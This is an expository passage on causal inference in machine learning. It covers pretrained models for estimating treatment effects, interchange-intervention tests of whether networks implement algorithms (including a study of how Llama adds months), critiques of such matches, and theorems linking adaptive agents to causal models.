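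In the first simulation, four variables influenced both treatment and outcome, and the researchers generated 200 data sets at each of three sizes. In the harder version, they gave the methods only complicated transformations of those variables. The table gives results for data sets of 1,200 people. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect.

| Method | Average bias, as a share of the true effect | Coverage |
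|---|---|---|
| Mitra | 3.2% | 94% |
| TabPFN | 6.0% | 93% |
| Best conventional ensemble | 12.2% | 69% |
| Simple regression | 30.2% | 5% |

Analysts often reweight the treated and untreated groups and check whether their measured features then match. This check would not have exposed the simple regression's bias, because after its reweighting the transformed variables looked well balanced even though the original ones were not.

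In the easier version, simple regression had the correct form by design, and the pretrained networks came close to matching it. The second simulation used real data on 4,802 mothers and children, with treatments and outcomes generated in 44 artificial ways. TabPFN's average bias there was 0.8%, half that of the next best method.

These results relied on cross-fitting, in which the prediction for each person uses only other people's data. Without it, TabPFN sometimes memorised who had received the treatment. In the second simulation, it separated treated from untreated people almost perfectly but estimated their true treatment probabilities worse than any other method did. As a result, the bias in the causal estimate rose to 2.68% with one of the two main estimators.

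Weckstein and colleagues designed every simulation so that the measured variables were sufficient to identify the effect. The study shows that better predictive models can estimate an identifiable effect more accurately, but it does not test whether they can make up for missing variables. They could not in the medical example above, because if the data don't record the patient's kind, the most accurate model of recovery will estimate that the treatment has zero effect in both worlds, although it raises the recovery rate by 25 percentage points in the second.

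### What accuracy does rule out

High held-out accuracy rules out any mechanism that would often fail on the kinds of cases in the test. Khanzadeh and colleagues repeated their experiment with some digits in random colours, so that a network relying on colour would make mistakes during training. The held-out column below is for images with matching colours, and the last two columns compare the networks with the shape rule on edited images.

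| Digits with a random colour | Held-out error, 60,000 training images | Error on edits, 1,000 training images | Error on edits, 60,000 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 26.4% | 26.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 26.1% | 13.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.4% | 22.6% | 3.2% |

More data helped only when it included exceptions to the colour pattern. Colour predicted the correct label perfectly on the held-out images, so the networks closest to the shape rule had the highest held-out error. Choosing among these networks by held-out accuracy would have favoured the ones that used colour.

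A test set with the same mixture of colours as the training data would have been better. If one digit in ten has a random colour, about one in 20 has the wrong colour for its size, and a network that uses only colour mislabels about 7% of images. A held-out error of 0.4% would therefore rule that network out. If one digit in 100 has a random colour, the colour-only network mislabels about 0.7% of images. It would then have a 47% chance of a perfect score on 100 test images, but less than a 0.1% chance on 1,000.

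## Can training for accuracy give a network the causal structure of its task?

The two models that predicted fever from contact reached the same outputs by different steps, so they could not be told apart by testing them on inputs. Researchers can distinguish such models by changing a network's internal state while it runs and checking whether the output changes as it would under a proposed algorithm. Atticus Geiger, Hanson Lu, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts made this method systematic in 2021. They used it to compare two networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, and found part of the task's structure in only one of them.

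### Swapping internal states

Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, and never makes a mistake. A researcher suspects that it first computes x + y, stores the result at some location inside the network, and then adds z. The test has three steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the state at the suspected location. If the hypothesis is right, this state stands for 9.
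3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite that location with the recorded state.

The hypothesis predicts an output of 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the output stays at 6, the location had no effect in this run. If it becomes 15, the location probably stores the whole sum. This procedure is called an interchange intervention.

One success is weak evidence. In this pair, each source number is 3 larger than the base number it replaces, so a location that stored x + z or y + z would also produce 12. A walk-through of the method by the Stanford AI Lab uses (1, 3, 5) as the base instead. The predicted output is then 14 if the location stores x + y, 13 if it stores x + z, and 12 if it stores y + z. Researchers therefore repeat the test with many pairs of inputs.

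The general definition needs an algorithm H, a network N, and an alignment map Π, which says what part of the network's state stands for each variable V of the algorithm. The same swap is made in both, using a base input b and a source input s:

output of H on b, with V taken from s = output of N on b, with Π(V) taken from s

If this equation holds for every b and s, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network with respect to V. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) measure partial success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the equation holds. Ordinary accuracy is the special case in which the base and the source are the same input (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025, *Causal Abstraction*).

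The alignment map must match different variables to separate parts of the network, though some parts may correspond to no variable. Each state must also have a consistent meaning. If two inputs put a location in exactly the same state, but the algorithm gives V a different value for each, that location cannot stand for V.

### A network that is always right and still fails

Perfect accuracy on every possible input does not guarantee a perfect score on swaps. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show this with a network small enough to check by hand. Its two inputs are each 1 (true) or 0 (false), and it should output "true" only if both are true. It computes two internal numbers:

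- A = 0.45·x₁ + 0.05·x₂
- B = 0.05·x₁ + 0.50·x₂

The network outputs "true" if A + B is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 in the other three cases, so the network is always right.

The proposed algorithm stores whether each input is true and then combines the two values. Suppose A represents the first value and B the second. Taking A from the input (1, 0) and B from (0, 1) should then give "true". But the sum is 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, which is below the threshold of 1, so the network outputs "false". A and B each contain a small contribution from the other input, and the sum can't pass 1 without these contributions. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%.

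No input to this network produces A = 0.45 and B = 0.50 together, so the network's accuracy doesn't depend on what it would output in that state. A single training step that targeted this swapped state raised the interchange intervention accuracy to 100% without changing the network's answers to any of the four ordinary inputs.

### Why reading information out is not enough

Before interchange interventions, researchers often looked for an algorithm's variables with probes, which are small models trained to predict some quantity from a network's internal state. As in the earlier example of refusal, a successful probe shows that a location contains the information, but the network may not use it.

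Suppose a network adds x, y and z using three internal neurons, which compute x + y, x, and y + z, and its output is the sum of the last two. A probe can read x + y from the first neuron without error. But the output ignores that neuron, so replacing its value on the input (1, 2, 3) with its value on (4, 5, 6) leaves the output at 6. The probe's success wrongly suggests that the network computes x + y and then adds z, when it actually adds x to y + z.

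A probe may do part of the computation itself. If one neuron stores x and another stores y, a probe trained on both can learn to add them. It would then predict x + y perfectly at a point where the network has not yet added them.

Probes are still useful for narrowing a search. A large network has too many combinations of neurons to test them all, so researchers at the Stanford AI Lab used probes and feature attribution to choose which locations to test with interventions.

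### Sentences with a known structure

Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts tested their method on a language task called MQNLI. Each example is a pair of sentences with nested quantifiers, such as "every" and "some". The network has to predict whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, correctly labeled as a contradiction, the first sentence states that every baker happily eats some stale bread, and the second states that some angry baker does not eat some bread.

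The task is suitable because a known procedure generated the labels. This tree-shaped procedure compares matching words in the two sentences, uses the results to compare the phrases that contain those words, and continues up to the whole sentences. In the baker example, one intermediate step finds that "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread". The procedure then combines this result with the rest of the two sentences, including the negation, to get a contradiction. Each intermediate result is a variable that researchers can look for inside a network.

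The pretrained language model BERT and a BiLSTM without such pretraining both exceeded 99% accuracy on the training examples. A BiLSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. The test examples were much harder, because the task's designers had split the data to make generalising as difficult as possible while keeping the task solvable in principle. BERT scored 88.5% on them and the BiLSTM 46.3%.

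For the interventions, the researchers used every ordered pair of 1,000 examples as base and source, which gave one million swaps for each combination of a variable and a location. They then looked for the largest subset of examples in which every swap between members produced the output that the tree predicted. The size of this subset indicates how much of the data the match between variable and location covers without exception. This test is stricter than an average, since a subset of 100 examples requires 10,000 successful swaps.

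BERT matched parts of the tree. Some locations behaved as though they stored the relation between two matching phrases, but only for some of the tree's variables and some of the examples. The BiLSTM showed no such structure. Probes would have suggested much more structure, because they could predict the intermediate relations at almost every location, while the interventions succeeded at only a few.

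### What the comparison says about accuracy

Both networks had almost the same accuracy in training, but only BERT had any of the tree's structure. Fitting the training examples therefore did not determine how a network computed its answers. BERT also did better on the test examples, but the study can't establish that its structure was the reason, because the two networks differ in many other ways. BERT's pretraining or its design could have produced both its structure and its higher test accuracy.

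BERT's partial match is also weaker evidence for what accuracy alone can produce than it appears. The researchers trained both networks on the relations between sub-phrases as well as on whole sentences. Those relations are the tree's intermediate results, so the training data contained direct information about the structure that the researchers later tested for with interventions. That information was evidently not enough to produce a partial match, because the BiLSTM was trained on it too and did not show one.

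The swaps also used only examples that BERT had labelled correctly, so they show something about how it reached its right answers, but not about how it handled the 11.5% of test examples it got wrong. On those, it might have made an error in one of the same steps or used a different method.

### Training a network to have a given structure

If accuracy does not reliably produce a structure, developers can train for the structure directly. In interchange intervention training, which researchers from the same group introduced in December 2021, the developer chooses an algorithm and decides in advance where the network should store each variable. During training, the developer swaps states between pairs of inputs and penalises the network when its output differs from the algorithm's:

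Σ over pairs (b, s) of Loss(output of H after the swap, output of N after the swap)

The correction passes back through the network's runs on both the base and the source. If this loss reaches zero for every pair, the algorithm is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on a task with four handwritten digits in a grid, similar to the pointer task described earlier. The top-left digit is the pointer. The answer is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. Certain digits never appeared in certain positions in training, such as 1, 2 or 3 at the top right. The test images contained these missing combinations.

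The researchers compared several ways of training the same image network. In the table, "swap accuracy" is interchange intervention accuracy.

| Training method | Accuracy, training images | Accuracy, test images | Swap accuracy, training images | Swap accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.1% | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Also predicting each digit from the internal state | 99.6% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
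| Also swapping parts of the images | 99.4% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Swapping internal states, same position only | 99.4% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| Swapping internal states, any positions | 99.6% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |

Ordinary training did produce much of the intended structure on familiar images. The network's 88.8% score on the swaps was clearly better than the little over 60% it would have scored by answering every image correctly but ignoring all swaps, if the digits were equally common. That baseline is high because many swaps, such as replacing a digit that the pointer does not select, should not change the answer. Geiger and colleagues attribute the result to the network's design, since its early layers keep information from each part of the picture roughly in place. On the test images, though, the network got every answer wrong, presumably because it had learned that certain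 digits do not occur in certain positions.

The second row shows the weakness of probes in another way. Its method trains the network to make each digit easy to predict from the matching part of its internal state, as if a probe's errors could change the network. The digits became readable, but test accuracy stayed at zero.

The large gain in the last row does not show that a better internal structure is enough to generalise. Swapping states between positions puts the network's representation of a 1 from the top left into the location for the top right, a combination the training images lacked. With swaps only between matching positions, the network had nearly perfect swap accuracy on training images but still failed the test. Cutting up the images and exchanging their parts also supplied missing combinations, and achieved most of the gain without touching the network's internals.

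Results on a second task were more mixed. The network read a command, such as one to go to a small red circle, and had to produce the moves that would take an agent there on a grid. The researchers trained it to store the target's size, colour and shape, and its distance from the agent, in separate places. Exact-match accuracy rose from 56.0% to 74.1% for new colour combinations and from 41.7% to 65.7% for new size combinations. But it rose only from 5.7% to 10.2% for new route lengths, and stayed near zero for new directions. Also training the network to predict the stored values raised these last two scores to 25.8% and 14.7%.

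The researchers also returned to MQNLI, training BERT to store the relation between the two verb phrases, as in the bread example, at the position of the first sentence's verb. When they chose the sixth layer or later, both ordinary accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy came close to 100%. For comparison, they trained BERT on extra sentence pairs made by exchanging verb phrases between examples. This model had perfect accuracy on the evaluation examples but very low interchange intervention accuracy.

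This is stronger evidence than the 2021 comparison gave that high held-out accuracy does not imply a particular structure, because the networks compared were all versions of BERT with the same pretraining. However, the result applies to only one variable and one set of chosen locations, so the network trained on extra sentences might have stored the same relation elsewhere.

### Learning where a variable is stored

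That possibility is hard to rule out by testing neurons one at a time, because a network can spread a variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables. Suppose an adding network stores S = x + y and z in two neurons as follows:

- n₁ = 0.6·S + 0.8·z
- n₂ = 0.8·S − 0.6·z

The output is 1.4·n₁ + 0.2·n₂, which always equals S + z. With the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 6), replacing the base's S with the source's should give 14. Swapping only n₁ gives 14.32 and swapping only n₂ gives 9.68, so neither neuron alone represents S. But the combination 0.6·n₁ + 0.8·n₂ equals S, and replacing its value with the source's while keeping z fixed gives 14.

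*Distributed alignment search* finds such combinations automatically. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method. It treats the network's state as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron and looks for a set of directions in that space that stands for the variable. If the columns of a matrix R are those directions, at right angles to one another and each of length one, a swap changes the base state to:

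h_new = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base)

After the swap, the part of the state along the chosen directions comes from the source, and the rest comes from the base. Gradient descent adjusts R until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed, so this search is meant to find structure already in the network, whereas interchange intervention training creates it. Researchers then score the result on swaps they did not use in the search, as in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025).

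The 2023 paper reports perfect matches in two small tasks, one judging whether two objects were equal and the other judging whether one word entailed another. The researchers then examined what the matching directions contained. They could break the entailment state down into parts that stood for the identities of the words, so the network may have passed on which words it had seen rather than a finished judgement about entailment. They could not break the equality state down into the identities of the objects, which is better evidence that the network had computed the relation itself.

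In the original method, researchers must choose the number of directions, usually by repeating the search with different numbers, which takes a lot of computation in large models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the number during the search by giving each dimension a weight between 0 and 1 that controls how much of it to swap. The researchers applied it to Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions.

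A flexible search can also find misleading matches. One reason is that swaps can put a network into states it does not normally enter, a problem that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines.

### How a language model adds months

In the tests on MQNLI and the pointer task, researchers knew which algorithm had produced the labels, but nobody gives a language model an algorithm for working out what month is six months after August. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search to find out how Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model from Meta, answers such questions.

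Earlier work had found that language models represent the months and the days of the week each as points arranged in a circle. Small networks trained on arithmetic that wraps around, such as adding hours on a clock face, also use circular representations to compute their answers. Llama might therefore add six months to August by rotating six places around the circle to February.

For offsets of up to one full cycle, Llama correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours. Most of its mistakes were on questions where the answer passes the end of the cycle, such as which month comes two months after December.

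They then looked for three variables at the last word of the question: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. In a typical test, they ran Llama on "six months after October" and "two months after April", then copied the starting month from the first question into the second. If they had found the right directions, Llama should answer December, two months after October.

Just before a block of neurons in layer 18, swapping the starting point or the offset worked more than 95% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Just after that block, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer worked almost every time. The block had apparently combined the two inputs. The same thing happened at the same layer when Llama added ordinary numbers, even though the researchers ran a separate search for each task.

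This suggested that Llama might be using ordinary addition for all four tasks. August is the eighth month, so it would compute 6 + 8 = 14 and only later convert 14 into February. The researchers tested this by swapping states between different kinds of question:

- They put the state from "6+8=" into a question about months. The hypothesis predicts February. For months, such swaps gave the predicted answer about as often as Llama normally answers correctly, and the success rate was at least 40% for all three kinds of cyclic question.
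- They put the state from "six months after August" into an addition problem. The hypothesis predicts 14. Llama gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, if one includes answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114. It never answered with the name of a month.

The second test also distinguishes addition from rotation around a circle. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so a model that rotated around the months would end up in the same place for both. After the swap, Llama gave different numbers for the two sums. The searches had never used swaps between months and numbers, so the directions could not have been fitted to produce these results.

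Further tests showed that the block represents a sum using several repeating cycles, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. A cycle of period 2 shows whether the sum is odd or even, and one of period 10 shows its last digit. The researchers found no cycle with the natural period of the task, such as 12 for months. They trained probes on addition problems to read these cycles, then used the probes' directions to change Llama's state during questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", changing the stored sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The interventions shifted the answers towards their targets in all three tasks, but the researchers had to amplify the signals tenfold, which suggests that other parts of the network also affect the answer.

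Llama's accuracy on ordinary addition depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the block. When the researchers switched them off, accuracy fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead switched off all the other neurons in the block, it fell only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even, and without those two, Llama gave more probability to neighbouring wrong answers.

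Llama does represent the months as a circle, which probes found at the word for the starting month in every layer tested. At the last word of the question, the probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the swaps showed that Llama had already combined the inputs at layer 18. Someone who relied on the probes alone could easily have concluded that Llama rotates around the circle.

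Training a model to predict text can produce reusable intermediate steps that nobody specified. Those steps don't have to follow the task's apparent structure. For example, the months repeat every 12, but Llama adds them as ordinary numbers and accounts for the repetition afterwards. It also performs poorly when asked explicitly for sums that wrap around at 7, 12 or 24.

The two-step account also helps explain Llama's mistakes. When Llama wrongly answered a question about months, such as which month is twenty months after October, swapping its internal state from that question into an addition problem produced the correct sum (here, 30) in 63% of cases. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how Llama does this conversion. They also studied only one model, and they asked only about moving forward in time,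 so Llama may use different steps to find the month four months before July.

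## How much does a match between a network and an algorithm prove?

A high interchange intervention accuracy is evidence that swapping certain internal states of a network changes its outputs as it would if the network carried out the tested algorithm. Researchers often conclude that the network does carry out the algorithm, but critics have found several ways for a network to pass this test without doing so.

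### Several algorithms can match one network

Suppose a network copies three numbers, x, y and z, into three neurons and then adds all three in a single step. One researcher suspects that it first computes x + y and then adds z. To test this, she runs the network on the base input (1, 3, 5) but replaces the values of the first two neurons with their values from the source input (4, 5, 6). The output becomes 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, as she predicted. Another researcher suspects that the network first computes y + z and then adds x. He replaces the values of the last two neurons instead, and the output becomes 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, as he predicted. Both hypotheses score 100% across all pairs of inputs, although the network never computes either partial sum.

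In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) describe a more general result by Méloux and colleagues (2025): one algorithm can match several parts of a network, and one part can match several algorithms. A match is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, to show that a network carries out an algorithm.

Both researchers' results are still true despite this ambiguity, because each algorithm correctly predicts what its own swaps do. The results conflict only if each researcher claims to have found the order in which the network performs the steps. Further tests can settle some of these conflicts. In the example, the neurons that supposedly hold x + y still contain x and y separately, so the addition has not happened yet. The same kind of check raised doubts about the entailment network described earlier, because its matching directions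 contained the identities of the words.

Different algorithms for the same task can also produce different internal states in a network. Sun and Toneva built networks by hand to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of their six algorithms sort the numbers, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. They then compared the networks' internal states and scored each pair of algorithms. A score near 1 meant the two algorithms' networks were indistinguishable, and a score near 0 meant they were easy to tell apart. The average was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. This comparison can narrow down which algorithm a network might be using, though networks that learn from data may not follow one algorithm as cleanly as networks built by hand.

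### A flexible enough map can match any algorithm

A more serious objection concerns the alignment map, which says what in the network stands for each variable of the algorithm. Distributed alignment search normally considers only rotations of the network's internal state, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that solves it. The theorem covers swaps between states that actual inputs can produce, and it makes five assumptions:

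- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always put each layer into different states.
- Each layer has states that lead to every possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual design for language models, almost surely satisfy the second assumption when their weights are random and their arithmetic is exact. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network, and no two produced the same state. The third assumption can fail in some language models, though in practice these models seem able to produce nearly every output.

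To see how the proof works, take a network that adds three whole numbers and a perverse algorithm that stores x − y and then adds 2y + z. The algorithm is always right, because (x − y) + 2y + z = x + y + z. The alignment map can be built as follows:

1. Re-encode each ordinary state so that every coordinate identifies the whole input by itself. This is possible because a coordinate can be any real number, and there are far more real numbers than inputs. Let one coordinate stand for x − y, which anyone who knows the input can work out.
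2. Take that coordinate from the source (4, 5, 6) and the others from the base (1, 3, 5). No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map is free to assign it to any unused network state.
3. The algorithm predicts −1 + 6 + 5 = 10. Assign the combination to an unused state from which the network outputs 10.

Doing this for every combination gives a perfect score. But building the map requires already knowing what the algorithm predicts and what the network outputs from each state. The algorithm's computation happens in the map, so we learn nothing from the match about how the network adds.

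The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks to serve as alignment maps. In one task, a small network received two pairs of number lists and had to say whether the lists were equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, two of the algorithms they tested matched the network much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. With non-linear maps, both matched almost perfectly in every layer, so a conclusion about where the network stores a variable would depend on the type of map.

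They then tried the same task on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Their most flexible map still achieved over 80% interchange intervention accuracy.

Even the non-linear maps failed for one algorithm, which stores a copy of the first list. Its score stayed around 50%. In a follow-up, the map scored over 99% on its training data when fitted to 1,000 examples, but no more than 55% when fitted to 1.28 million. The researchers conclude that the map was probably too small to represent the complicated function in the proof.

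The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to name the indirect object of a sentence. After a sentence about Juana and Kristi, for example, the words "Kristi gave it to" should lead to "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose between them. Sutter and colleagues tested small open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger sizes ever learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Because these models had not been trained, the solution must have come from the maps.

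The same experiments also partly support the method. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Training evidently made it possible for much simpler maps to find the order of the names.

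The linear maps' scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that these maps reveal more about the model, but they could not justify this formally. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it too may have supplied part of the answer.

The theorem does little to undermine studies that don't allow such flexible maps. For example, the 2021 comparison of BERT with a BiLSTM used fixed locations instead of a learned map, and the BiLSTM failed the test, which shows that a negative result was possible.

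### Even a linear map can join unrelated directions

False matches can still occur when the map is required to be linear. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe some that combine two directions in a network's internal state. One direction separates the inputs into groups, and the other steers the output, but the network does not normally use the first to control the second.

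Their main example is a language model in which the gender of a sentence's subject seems to control whether the verb is singular or plural. English has no such rule. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a map can create one. Suppose the model's internal state contains two numbers:

- The first is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, but no later part of the model uses it.
- The second controls the verb. The model writes "are" if it is above 0 and "is" otherwise. For one man or one woman, it is −0.5.

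The state is therefore (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman". Copying either number from the woman's sentence into the man's leaves the verb unchanged. But if a researcher swaps the states along the diagonal, the direction that gives both numbers equal weight, each of the man's numbers rises by 1. His state becomes (0, 0.5) and the model writes "are", because the swap converts part of the difference in gender into a change in the number that controls the verb.

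A rotation can find this diagonal, but it cannot make the push larger. If the second number had started at −1.5, the swap would have raised it only to −0.5, and the verb would have stayed singular. A general linear map can also stretch the space, so it could make the push large enough.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs, a different direction steers the output, and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with the variation within each group. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

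They then looked for the false gender rule in real models, using a map that was only slightly more flexible than a rotation because it could stretch just two dimensions. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5b, swaps from sentences of the other gender raised the odds of the verb form that the false rule predicts about 17-fold with this map and about 8-fold with rotations. In GPT2-medium, the increase was about 12-fold with either map, so restricting the search to rotations gave no protection.

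Checking the models' ordinary outputs would reveal this mistake, because the supposed algorithm predicts a plural verb after "the woman" even without a swap, and the models do not normally write one. The researchers' second experiment is more worrying because the same check does not reveal the mistake.

#### A false carry in addition

In two-digit addition, people carry a one when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Researchers had proposed that language models might store this carry as a variable. Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the study of months, answers over 99% of these problems correctly, but searches using rotations had not found a carry variable in it.

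Sutter and colleagues used their slightly more flexible map. If the map locates the carry, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. In layer 20, such copying gave the predicted answer in at least 96.6% of tests.

The researchers then searched for variables that changed the answer by each amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Each search also succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. A carry gives no reason to change a sum by any of these amounts, so the high score for 10 is weak evidence that the model uses the carry in this form.

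They also removed the two dimensions they had found with the map. Llama's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. In the study of months, by contrast, the same model had lost most of its accuracy on addition when 28 neurons were switched off. Removal is not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Llama may also represent the carry in a non-linear way that these tests missed.

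#### When is a match an illusion?

Sutter and colleagues recount an earlier dispute over a similar problem. Makelov and colleagues (2024) described "interpretability illusions", in which a swap combines a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally inactive but can change the output. They considered these matches misleading because they depended on information that the later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable can also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a match that uses such a direction is not necessarily false.

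Part of this dispute doesn't apply to parasite features, because both directions can be active and useful when the network runs normally. The objection to them is that the network doesn't use the two directions together. However, Sutter and colleagues have no general definition of when two directions work independently. Researchers can tell for gender and verbs because they know English, but for a task that nobody understands well, they would need evidence from other tests.

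### Checks on a match

Researchers can make a match more informative by choosing the kind of map before they see the results. A simple map is less able to create the match itself, but one that is too simple can miss variables that the network uses. The 2025 experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that researchers should report scores for maps of several levels of complexity. Researchers who used probes also struggled to choose how complex a probe should be, and never agreed on a solution.

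An untrained copy of the network is a useful baseline. If the same kind of map scores 100% on both the trained and untrained versions, the score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. A much higher score on the trained version is better evidence, but it can still mislead, because training can also create the directions that parasite features combine. Searching for deliberately absurd variables, as in the addition experiment, helps expose such features.

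Testing a map on new inputs can reveal that it has memorised its training examples. In the indirect-object task, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another. Its interchange intervention accuracy on the new names was low. The perfect scores on untrained models came from tests that did not separate the names this way.

But parasite features can pass this kind of test. In another experiment from the 2026 paper, Sutter and colleagues gave Llama short reviews of subjects such as films and meals. They trained a map to make a review's subject control whether the model labelled the review positive or negative, regardless of the adjectives. When they tested it with new nouns and adjectives, swaps between the two kinds of subject still raised the odds of the intended label over the other by a factor of 37.

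The pattern of outputs around a match can help identify such cases. Sutter and colleagues moved the internal state to many points in the two dimensions they had found and recorded the output at each. For the false gender rule and the addition task, the inputs separated along one direction while the output changed along a perpendicular one. For the genuine rule that singular and plural subjects take different verbs, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

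#### Error bounds on the score

Even a well-chosen test gives only an estimate, because researchers try a limited number of swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines the true score as an average over a stated range of inputs and swaps, then calculates how far the estimate could be from it. For a number of random swaps n fixed in advance, the simplest bound at 95% confidence is:

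error ≤ √(ln(40) / 2n)

About 740 swaps are enough for a margin of 5 percentage points, but a margin of 1 point takes about 18,400. This bound does not hold if researchers keep checking the score and stop when it looks good. Asiaee provides other bounds that remain valid however often they check, including one that needs fewer swaps when the results vary little. Researchers who test many layers and report the best one also need a stricter standard, such as dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of layers.

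Asiaee applied these bounds to a network that recognises handwritten digits and has 512 units in its second hidden layer. The simplified versions in the table kept 256 of those units. To test each version, Asiaee swapped each remaining unit with a fixed probability, then checked whether the original and simplified networks gave the same answer. The last column uses the bound that adapts to the variation in the results.

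| How Asiaee simplified the network | Agreement, 1 in 2 units swapped | Agreement, 1 in 10 units swapped | Tests to certify at least 90% agreement, 1 in 10 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the units that varied most | 68.9% | 99.0% | 64 |
| Merged units | 55.9% | 98.4% | 93 |
| Kept random units | 52.1% | 95.4% | 249 |

None of the 12 simplified networks in the study reached the 90% standard with half the units swapped. A score of 99% therefore means little unless researchers also report which swaps they sampled. The bounds also don't establish whether the algorithm is the right one, because a parasite feature with a high enough score would pass as easily as a genuine variable.

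### What a match supports after these checks

If a simple map, chosen in advance, scores highly on new inputs and much lower on an untrained network, and the error bound is narrow, researchers can conclude that training has given the network an internal state that responds to the tested swaps as the algorithm's variable should. To conclude that the network normally relies on this state, they also need evidence such as a large drop in accuracy when they remove it. Even then, another algorithm may describe the same network equally well.

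The study of months provides some of this additional evidence. Its map also produced the right sums in addition problems, which we wouldn't expect if it had only learned to steer answers towards certain months. Together with the damage from switching off the 28 neurons, this makes it likely that Llama reuses ordinary addition, at least for the kinds of question in the study.

A match also does not show whether the algorithm's variables cause the target in the world. An algorithm that reads each digit's colour could perfectly match a network trained on the coloured-digit task and pass all these checks, even if shape alone determined the correct label.

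## Must a system that adapts to change have learned a causal model?

Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that if a system's decisions stay close to the best possible under a large enough set of interventions, or changes to its environment, the system must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. They call such a system an agent, which can be anything from a classifier to a doctor.

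### The theorems

In their setting, an agent makes a decision D, possibly after observing some variables, and receives a utility U, a number that measures how well the decision turned out. For a classifier, the decision is the predicted label and the utility is minus the loss. A policy π is a rule for choosing D from the observations. The regret δ is the average utility the agent loses by not using the best policy, π*:

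δ = E[U under π*] − E[U under π]

The environment changes through local interventions, which alter a variable's value in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable. For example, a local intervention might set the variable to a constant, shift it by a fixed amount, or turn every yes into a no. A mixture of interventions applies one of several at random, with stated probabilities.

Theorem 1 concerns agents with no regret. For almost all environments, anyone who has such an agent's policy for every mixture of local interventions can work out the causal graph G and the joint distribution P of all the variables that influence the utility. These variables can include ones the agent never observes.

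Theorem 2 allows a regret of up to δ under every mixture. The recovered probabilities P′ then satisfy

|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ)

for each variable vᵢ and its direct causes paᵢ. The bound γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero, and it grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The recovered graph may lack some weak links, but it contains no false ones. A third theorem gives the converse: an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

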